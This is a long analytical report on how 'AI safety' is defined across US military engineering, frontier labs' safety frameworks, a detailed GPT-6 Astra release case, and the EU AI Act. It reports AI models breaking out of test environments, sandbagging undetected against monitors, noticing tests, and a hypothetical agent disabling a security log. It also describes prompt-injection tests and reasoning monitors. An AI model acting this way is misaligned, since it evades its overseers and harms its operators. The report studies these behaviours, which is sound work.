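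Senator Ruben Gallego, worried about speed, wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would protect people if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment (Gallego, 2026). His office published a list of questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, how it would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether enemies might deliberately cause an incident with an autonomous weapon so that the United States loses access to a foreign base (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). An engineer would call the first two safety questions and the third a security question, though all three could concern the same misfire.

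Congress may put some of the requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate panel's approval of such rules in July. According to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the Washington news site NOTUS, the annual defense bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing. A law would be harder to revise than a directive, which the department can rewrite itself.

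Britain's rules cover all military AI, including software unrelated to weapons. The Ministry of Defence issued the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It makes named senior officers in each major defense organization responsible for AI, and requires teams to assess ethical, safety and security risks throughout a system's life. "Dependable" is a useful word here because it means both that a system doesn't hurt the wrong people and that it works when soldiers need it. British defense contractors have also long written safety cases like the one for Zhao's hypothetical car.

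### A weapon that works when ordered

The American directive likewise covers both accidents and interference. Its stated aim is to make failures that lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 edition's list of causes, which includes human error, malfunctions and coding mistakes as well as enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain. Listing them together makes sense from the standpoint of a soldier whom the weapon might hit by mistake, because the danger is the same whether a programmer or a foreign spy caused the fault.

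The two concerns conflict when the same part of a system serves one and threatens the other. The device that stops the air base's gun from firing on friendly helicopters will also protect enemy drones if an enemy learns to imitate the coded reply. Similarly, a safety engineer may want a remote off switch in case the software misbehaves, while a commander may worry that someone else could use it to disable the weapon during a battle.

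A commercial AI model may refuse a military request because of its training, and the developer's terms may forbid some military uses. The developer may consider these limits safety measures, but a commander who needs the answer may see a refusal as a malfunction, or as interference by a company outside the chain of command. MIL-STD-882E only partly supports the commander's view. It treats a function as safety-critical if its failure to operate would directly cause a severe mishap, as when an ejection seat doesn't fire. A refusal to help plan a strike usually makes the military less effective but doesn't cause an accident.

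The Pentagon also has ordinary security reasons to distrust commercial models. Jane Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, warned that they have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and are "not recommended for operational use cases". Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) cite her warning in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* and argue that a military model not separated enough from its commercial version inherits weaknesses from the commercial supply chain. Both are critics of military AI, but on this point they agree with officials who want more control over their suppliers.

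### From "reliable" to "objectively truthful"

In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means that each AI capability has a well-defined use and that the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within that use. "Governable" means that people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. System safety engineers would recognize both requirements. "Equitable" concerns unintended bias, which is familiar to fairness researchers.

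The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 redefined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful" capabilities that the department uses securely and within the law. Hegseth rejected models tuned for ideological reasons and wanted models free of usage restrictions that could limit lawful military work. His position on usage restrictions became part of the department's dispute with Anthropic. The strategy also treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

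The new definition keeps security and legality from the older vocabulary but omits bias, traceability, the ability to switch a system off, and testing for a defined use. Truthfulness is a poor substitute for that testing. A true answer can get someone killed, for example if an assistant gives a patrol's position to someone who shouldn't have it. The air base's classifier could be unsafe because it is wrong too often, and a benchmark for truthful answers to written questions would not measure its error rate.

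The Air Force was still using the standard's risk matrix four months after the strategy appeared, so the new definition does not mean that the department has stopped doing safety engineering. An official meaning can differ from a working one, as Haslanger's example of tardy pupils shows. The older word has also survived, since the June memorandum asked agencies to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI. Continued safety engineering depends largely on program offices keeping the time and staff to do the analysis, and the strategy's emphasis on speed makes Gallego's worry about compressed testing reasonable.

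### Have AI developers emptied the words?

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, think AI developers and the organizations around them are mainly responsible for the damage to safety engineering. They accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", meaning keeping the field's respected terms while removing the methods that gave those terms their value.

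According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI developers often use "safety" to mean alignment or limits on a model's dangerous capabilities. Engineers ask what harm a system could do to its surroundings in a given use, including harm from doing exactly what its designers intended. Khlaaf and Myers West compare an all-purpose safety test for AI to a single test for every kind of vehicle. Aviation regulators instead certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type.

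Khlaaf and Myers West's second example is the safety case. In engineering, people first decide how much risk to tolerate, then use the safety case to show that the system stays within that limit. In its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks, Google DeepMind described a robustness target that it would set "based on a safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West object that this reverses the order, because a company could fit the target to whatever its argument can support. They also criticize labs for claiming that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without giving a probability or defining a catastrophe.

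The third example is red-teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organization can detect it and respond. AI developers use the word for probing a model until it produces something harmful, and then adjusting its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West think stress-testing would be a better name for this. Red-teaming is the weakest of their three examples, since the military already had more than one meaning for the word. DeLuca and Vega's slides on civilian harm describe red teams that challenge a commander's plans by thinking like the enemy, without attacking a computer system.

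To show what a real target looks like, Khlaaf and Myers West use safety integrity levels, or SILs, which express how dependable a protective function has to be when something calls on it:

| Level | Chance of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

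The last column is one divided by the chance of failure. If a dangerous situation arises once a year and people will tolerate an accident once in 1,000 years, the protection has to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. It can then fail at most 0.1% of the times it is needed, which puts it on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The device that blocks the air base's gun fails 1% of the time, so it only just reaches SIL 2.

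Proving such numbers by testing takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a function fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, testers need about 3,000 representative trials without a failure. For one in 10,000, where SIL 4 begins, they need about 30,000. A language model that handles 99% of dangerous requests correctly may score well on a benchmark, but if every error could cause an accident, it would be no more dependable than the device on the gun.

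The developers' best reply is that a general-purpose model has no single use for which to set a target failure rate. The same model might summarize maintenance records and help choose military targets. An error in the first job could waste a mechanic's time, while an error in the second could kill people, so no single rate would be right for both. The developer often can't know who will rely on the model, how often, or what other protections they will have. Labs therefore test for dangerous abilities and set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they strengthen their safeguards. They can measure these abilities before any customer has built a system.

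The reply explains why a lab can't set one target for every customer, but the buyer is still responsible for setting one for its own use. Once the Pentagon puts a model into a targeting aid, the use is known. The Pentagon's engineers can set a limit for the whole aid, including the people and devices that catch the model's errors, and the lab can supply measured error rates and tell the Pentagon when it changes the model. If a lab instead offers its general tests as proof that the aid is safe, Khlaaf and Myers West's objection fully applies.

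They do ask for more numerical precision than the Pentagon's own standard. When a software function's failure rate is unknown, the standard relies on required analysis and testing instead. Some researchers have tried to make general safety arguments easier to verify, but Khlaaf and Myers West object that this work still lacks concrete risk thresholds and lets "AI advisors" decide how much risk is acceptable. A program office could answer that objection for a particular weapon, because the standard already requires an official to accept the remaining risk.

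## What AI safety means in frontier AI labs

Frontier labs' most formal safety policies concern disasters that could kill thousands of people or more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have such a policy. Staff test new models for a short list of dangerous capabilities, and a model that reaches the threshold for one of them needs stronger safeguards.

These harms are on a different scale from those in military engineering. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under MIL-STD-882E, an accident that kills one person or costs $10 million is Catastrophic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses the word "catastrophic", but for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The crash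 of an expensive drone could be Catastrophic to an Air Force safety engineer but far too small for either company's policy to cover.

### The three policies

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Existential threats and the destabilization of global systems | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm, with no fixed number of deaths or dollars |
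| Thresholds | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; ability to sabotage high-stakes work; automated research | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, with exploratory levels for misalignment |
| Safeguards | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, protection against theft of the model, monitoring, published risk reports | At High, protection against misuse before release and against theft; at Critical, safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Protection against theft, and a safety case before release |
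| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and an outside trust | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | Internal governance bodies, which review the safety case |

All three companies worry about biological weapons and about AI that speeds up its own development. They agree less about other risks. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI used to track persuasion, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved it to the company's usage rules and its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model that is good at persuading people of dangerous beliefs could therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but come under ordinary usage rules at OpenAI.

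OpenAI most closely tracks abilities that meet five criteria. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Suppose thousands of employers use a model that rejects qualified older applicants. Over ten years, the lost wages might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to count as severe. But employers discriminated long before 2021, and courts could stop the practice and order compensation. The framework would therefore probably exclude this case, so it leaves out some harms because they are slow or familiar, however large they are.

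Some thresholds are hard to define precisely. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic (2026) also wrote that ruling out a related threshold in its previous policy took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

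Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do when a model reaches a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organization, says the first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced this commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry that it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic reasons that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It still commits to delay a highly capable model in some cases, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one.

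The argument is reasonable, but it makes the acceptable level of risk depend partly on what other companies do. A weapons program can't accept a High risk because another country's gun is less safe. Anthropic also requires approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

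According to GovAI, policies like these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic deals with statutory definitions in documents separate from its policy, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal duties.

### From a test result to a release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find flaws unknown to the software's makers in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given one broad instruction.

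On August 6, 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule this out. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and monitored Astra's reasoning wherever it worked as an agent.

OpenAI already had reason to be careful, because earlier that summer agents based on other models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. On August 18, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power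 as the work being monitored. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false, they were supposed to pause the work.

*Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, gave fuller test results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI wrote a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it built one attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

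OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, but no single score determined this. OpenAI relied partly on judgment, because the threshold refers to "many" systems and the published examples of expert testing cover one browser and one operating system.

The company then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. In testing, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break the rules on its own. In tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, models were given extremely hard tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

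A refusal rate of 91.5% means a failure rate of 8.5%, which would only just reach the lowest level of dependability on the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West favor. The comparison is harsh, because the tests used deliberately difficult attacks and OpenAI has further layers of protection, including automated filters and limits on who can use the strongest abilities. But although OpenAI says in the announcement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, it gives no failure rate for all the layers together and no rate that it would consider tolerable.

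OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused a good deal of work, but smaller training runs continued under tighter controls, and a large one restarted on August 28. Four days later the company announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. Until then it had said only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, so the rule arguably never took effect. Under a more cautious reading, the rule would have applied from August 7.

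Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and company leaders can approve or reject its advice. American weapons rules require a representative of a system's future users to agree to its more serious risks, but OpenAI's framework gives no such say to the hospitals or power companies that a cyberattack might hit. There is also some doubt about who does the internal assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for them in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

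OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations got the model first, that paying customers would follow within days, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed in November. Both have the same Critical rating for cybersecurity, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two, also reached High for self-improvement.

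### Misuse, alignment and everyday rules

Suppose three things go wrong with the same model in one week. A user tricks it into explaining how to spread a dangerous virus. While working as a software company's coding agent, it switches off a security log because the log is slowing it down. It also gives a 15-year-old tips on skipping meals without her parents noticing.

The lab would call all three safety failures. In the virus case, a person with bad intentions uses the model's knowledge, and the remedies are refusals, filters and checks on who has access. The coding agent's behavior is an alignment failure because the agent acts against the company that runs it, with no bad user involved. The lab has to change how it trains the model or what the model can reach. The dieting tips break a content rule. They could seriously harm one girl, but no capability threshold covers them, and the same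 answer might be acceptable if a doctor asked.

OpenAI explicitly distinguished misuse from alignment for Astra. Its safeguards had to stop malicious people from using the model and stop the model from taking unauthorized actions when no malicious person was involved. The second requirement applied even before release, because Astra could do damage from inside OpenAI's own computers.

A failure of alignment could make the tests for misuse worthless, because a lab can learn what a model could do for a terrorist only if the model performs as well as it can in those tests. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, could seem too weak to need safeguards. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra could underperform without being caught when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests that instruct the model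 to evade monitoring, and Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol in the company's alignment tests overall.

Usage restrictions usually belong with the everyday rules, but they bind the customer through a contract, and a model may be able and willing to do what they forbid. Anthropic's two limits on military use, which concern mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, are usage restrictions. Neither is among the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which covers catastrophic risk and leaves such matters to the company's usage policy. An official who had read only the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would not have expected these limits.

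### Sorting a system card

A system card is the document in which a lab describes how it tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers all three meanings, mostly in separate chapters:

| Chapter | A question it tests | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model Safety | Does the model follow stricter rules with teenagers? | Everyday content rules |
| Robustness | Can an attacker trick it into helping with a weapon? | Mostly misuse |
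| Health; Hallucinations | Does it give sound medical answers and avoid inventing facts? | Everyday reliability |
| Alignment | Does it stay within its instructions when it could cheat? | Alignment |
| Monitorability | Can a monitor that reads its reasoning catch it in sabotage? | Alignment |
| Preparedness | Can it find and exploit unknown flaws in software? | Catastrophic misuse, and alignment where the model acts alone |

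The only one of these chapters with "safety" in its title is about everyday content. Some of its tests check whether the model can tell from a whole conversation that a user is thinking of suicide when no single message shows it. Astra should also refuse romantic role-play with teenagers and avoid presenting itself to them as a substitute for friends. The chapter also measures whether Astra mistakenly refuses harmless requests. These "model safety" tests don't cover cyberattacks, so a customer who asked whether Astra had passed them would learn nothing about that risk.

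The Robustness chapter is harder to sort because one set of trick requests covers biological, violent and cyber risks together, so it tests both catastrophic misuse and ordinary content rules. In another test, an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers and tries again, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. This standard is demanding because even if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

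The same chapter covers tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. A fraudster might write to the insurer and include, in tiny print, an instruction for its claims assistant to approve the payment. Astra resisted 99.79% of the hidden instructions in OpenAI's tests, compared with 96.23% before, so failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. The case involves both misuse and alignment because an outsider turns the model against its operator, though a privacy officer would classify it as a security problem.

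Alignment tests come closest to data managers' concerns. OpenAI placed models in simulated offices and checked for unauthorized transactions, lost data and excessive access. The assistant that deleted the only copies of pension files would have failed these tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. But testing the model alone cannot establish whether Tom in sales should be able to open Dana's personnel file.

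On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the alignment chapter that a test without failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that models sometimes realize they are being tested. The warning applies to Astra's perfect result in the test based on the Hugging Face break-in. Weapons testers face the same difficulty with fog and new paint schemes.

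### What lawmakers hear

In testimony to a US Senate judiciary subcommittee in July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sorted AI risks by how soon they would arrive. He said problems with bias, privacy, copyright and misinformation already existed. Within two or three years, he thought, models might let many more people carry out large biological attacks. In the longer run, highly autonomous AI might threaten all of humanity.

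Amodei concentrated on the biological threat, which Anthropic had studied with outside experts. He asked for tighter security around chips and models, a system of testing and auditing for powerful new models, and funding for better ways to measure what models can do. The senators therefore heard about all the main kinds of harm, but the proposals mainly addressed catastrophic ones. The same tests probably would not have caught a bank's biased lending model, though a senator might have assumed they would.

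Amodei's forecast predicted his own company's actions fairly well. In May 2025, less than two years later, Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that a new model would give meaningful help with such weapons. The company acted out of caution, so this doesn't prove that an attack had become likely. It does suggest that Amodei gave senators the meaning of safety that Anthropic used in practice.

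### A broad or a narrow meaning

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field should define safety more broadly. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems.

To show that researchers already profess this broad meaning, they cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a Washington research group), the US AI Safety Institute and Wikipedia, which all describe the field roughly as preventing harm. The agreement is looser than they suggest, because the first two definitions refer to "unintended" behavior, which would exclude harm that a terrorist deliberately causes with a chatbot.

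Harding and Kirk-Giannini point to work on bias, misinformation, privacy, the use of artists' work without consent, and the concentration of power. All of it aims to reduce harm from AI, yet people in AI safety often treat it as marginal or as somebody else's job. Harding and Kirk-Giannini blame the habits of describing the field's goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems and treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West, by contrast, complain that labs do too little safety engineering.

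They care about the label because a field's boundaries influence who gets funding, whose work researchers read and whom politicians call as experts. They also argue that work on social harms and work on catastrophic harms are more alike than the division implies. The same kind of test can check whether a model will write hate speech or explain how to make a dangerous chemical. Research into how a model reaches its answers could help detect deception, as well as discrimination that isn't visible in the answers alone. They want researchers in the two areas to work together more closely, and priorities to depend on the merits of each project.

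The labs have a decent case for keeping their policies narrow. Different risks require different experts, since a virologist who can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen has no particular insight into eating disorders. A single safety budget could also drift toward what users complain about every day, such as upsetting answers and refusals that waste their time, and away from catastrophes that haven't happened yet. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic likewise wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most.

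This is a good argument for separate teams and funding, but it doesn't settle which teams can call their work "safety." Hospitals have different specialists for infections and surgical errors, and call both patient safety. A lab could likewise call both kinds of work "safety" and put "catastrophic risk" in the title of its policy on catastrophic risk. Yudkowsky's wish for different names supports such specific titles, as does ISO/IEC's advice to replace "safety" with the specific objective.

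Astra's system card only partly fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's description. OpenAI delayed a real product over what it could already do, so the catastrophic risk is no longer a matter of future systems. Everyday harms also have their own chapters, but according to the contents list that OpenAI published with the card, content rules, health and hallucinations take up about nine pages, compared with about 50 for alignment and monitorability. Page counts are a crude measure, because a test for hidden sabotage takes longer to explain than a test for gore. The delays are better evidence, and OpenAI attributed them to cyber misuse and unauthorized actions by models. In the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the assessment of catastrophic risks comes immediately after the introductory chapters.

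The nine chapters before Preparedness in the Astra card have no heading for bias or privacy, although OpenAI mentions filtering its training data to reduce personal information. One reason may be that some social harms are hard to detect from inside a lab. A tester can tell from one conversation that a model gave a teenager dangerous dieting advice. But checking whether a model unfairly rejects older job applicants requires comparing thousands of decisions, and the employer has those records.

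## The EU AI Act and US frontier AI laws

The EU AI Act of 2024 combines most of the meanings of safety in a single law, though it excludes military AI. It places separate legal duties on employers in the European Union who use AI to sort job applicants and on the companies that sell them the software. It also covers AI in elevators and medical devices and sets rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

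The Act doesn't define "safety". The original text, archived as AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), defines 68 terms, including "safety component" and "risk", and its definition of risk is similar to Guide 51's. The Act aims to protect "health, safety, fundamental rights", so it classes discrimination as a rights issue, separate from safety. Companies must still manage risks to both safety and rights through the same procedure.

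### High-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Older EU law requires an outside body to approve some elevators and medical devices, and an AI safety component in one of them is high-risk. AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit and policing, is also high-risk.

Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer. In an example from the European Commission, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider and a bank that uses the tool is the deployer.

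Safety engineers would recognize the procedure in Article 9. The provider lists and estimates foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse. It then reduces them in much the same order as in Guide 51, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

Suppose the developer of the CV tool decides that it must shortlist women at no less than 90% of the rate for men. The developer tests the tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications. The tool shortlists 200 men and 140 women, a ratio of 70%, because it marks people down for career gaps. The developer stops the tool from using career gaps and tests it again. It now shortlists 190 men and 175 women, a ratio of 92%, and passes.

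This is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West want, because the developer set the limit before the test and for a known use. But the Act contains no figure for acceptable bias, so another company could choose 75%, and a regulator would have to argue that this was too low.

Article 10 makes many of a data steward's checks legal requirements. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to examine where their data came from, how people labeled and cleaned it, what is missing from it, and why any personal data was originally collected. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also look for biases that could endanger people's health and safety or lead to illegal discrimination.

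Checking for bias can conflict with privacy. To find out whether the CV tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the developer needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which is among the kinds of data the GDPR protects most. The Act allows the developer to use this data only if other data, including artificial data, wouldn't work. The developer must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it after correcting the bias. In July 2026 the EU extended this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk.

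A privacy officer and a fairness auditor can work with this rule without agreeing on what makes the tool safe, because it specifies which data may be shared and for how long. Grinnell's labeling rules gave the trappers similarly specific instructions.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test the models against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on.

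The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike OpenAI's policy, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for a risk to qualify.

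A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to carry out these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed its Safety and Security chapter, which works roughly as follows:

1. The lab writes a framework that defines levels of risk and states in advance which it will accept.
2. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation.
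3. It tests the model, often with outside evaluators, and estimates each risk.
4. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.
5. It sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The steps closely resemble the labs' own policies, and the risk levels work much like capability thresholds. But a lab now has to explain its decisions to a regulator, and it can't drop any of the four risks. For example, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, but as a signatory it still has to assess harmful manipulation.

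The four compulsory risks are narrower than the Act's definition, which includes fundamental rights. Signatories must consider other risks too, but have more discretion over them. For instance, widespread age discrimination in hiring violates a fundamental right, but a much weaker model could discriminate in the same way, so the risk may not be specific to advanced capabilities. A lab could reasonably leave it out and expect hiring rules to cover it.

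Labs that don't sign the Code have to show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The official reasons, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, are mostly about legal authority. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the recital describes public international law as a more appropriate framework for lethal force. The exclusion therefore doesn't imply that military AI is safe or low-risk.

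Whether the EU AI Act covers a system depends on how people use it. If an army lends the police its software for recognizing people in drone footage, the police have to make sure the software complies with the Act. A product sold to both armies and police forces is covered from the start, though the army's own use remains exempt. An army's military use of a civilian product is also exempt.

An article on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. A system that looks for terrorists at a railway station could arguably serve either. The AI Act excludes national security but not public security, so whether anyone has to check the system for bias could depend on how it is labeled.

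### The timetable after the 2026 changes

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026. The main dates are now:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
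| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses such as hiring (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally August 2, 2027) |

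For some systems, the delay is longer than the new dates suggest. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a CV-screening tool before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long for most hiring tools, because software built on language models changes often and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change. Data protection and employment law apply throughout.

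### One model, three customers

Suppose a lab releases a frontier model in early 2028, when the hiring rules will be in force. The AI Office supervises the model, and the lab must give it the systemic-risk assessment and the safety report. According to the European Commission, these duties continue when other companies build the model into their products. The lab's tests cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and may not show an employer whether the model ranks job applicants fairly.

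A software company then builds a CV tool on the model and sells it to a bank. The company is the provider, so it must manage the risks, check the data and keep records. The bank must use the tool as instructed and assign people to oversee it. A national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that polices product safety, supervises both. If the lab had built the CV tool itself, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the national authority would still supervise the bank.

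Several regulators could investigate the same biased shortlist. The market surveillance authority would check whether the software company managed the risk properly. A data protection regulator would check whether the bank had a lawful basis for using the applicants' data. An equality body might investigate discrimination, and under the 2026 changes it can obtain the AI Act paperwork through the market surveillance authority. The bank may have to answer similar questions more than once, but each regulator is looking for a different violation.

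Article 10 is harder for the software company to comply with. It can examine its own test data and any CVs it used to adapt the model, but the lab holds the original training data and publishes only a summary. The Act requires a written agreement specifying the information and technical access the lab will provide. Whether the company can find the source of a bias will depend on how much the lab agrees to share.

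The bank's staff might instead paste applications into the lab's general chatbot and ask it for a ranking. The bank can then become the provider, with all of a provider's duties, because it has put a general system to a high-risk use. The lab would normally have to help by sharing documentation and known failures. But it doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A sentence in the lab's terms could therefore leave the bank to meet all of those duties without the lab's help, even though it knows very little about the model.

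Finally, an army uses the model in software that ranks targets. Articles 9 and 10 don't apply to the targeting software, and no EU regulator supervises it. The lab still has its duties for the model, because Article 2(3) excludes only military systems and the lab also sells the model to civilians. But the lab doesn't have to include in its safety report how often the targeting software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The army's engineers have to find this out, and they have to get any information they need from the lab through the contract, because the AI Act doesn't entitle them to it.

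The exclusion is also unclear in borderline cases. If the army uses the CV tool to hire cooks for a barracks, it could argue that staffing a base is a military purpose. A rejected cook could answer that this was ordinary hiring, with the same risk of discrimination as at the bank.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws specifically for frontier models, and both laws define a catastrophe by the size of the harm. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, after the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

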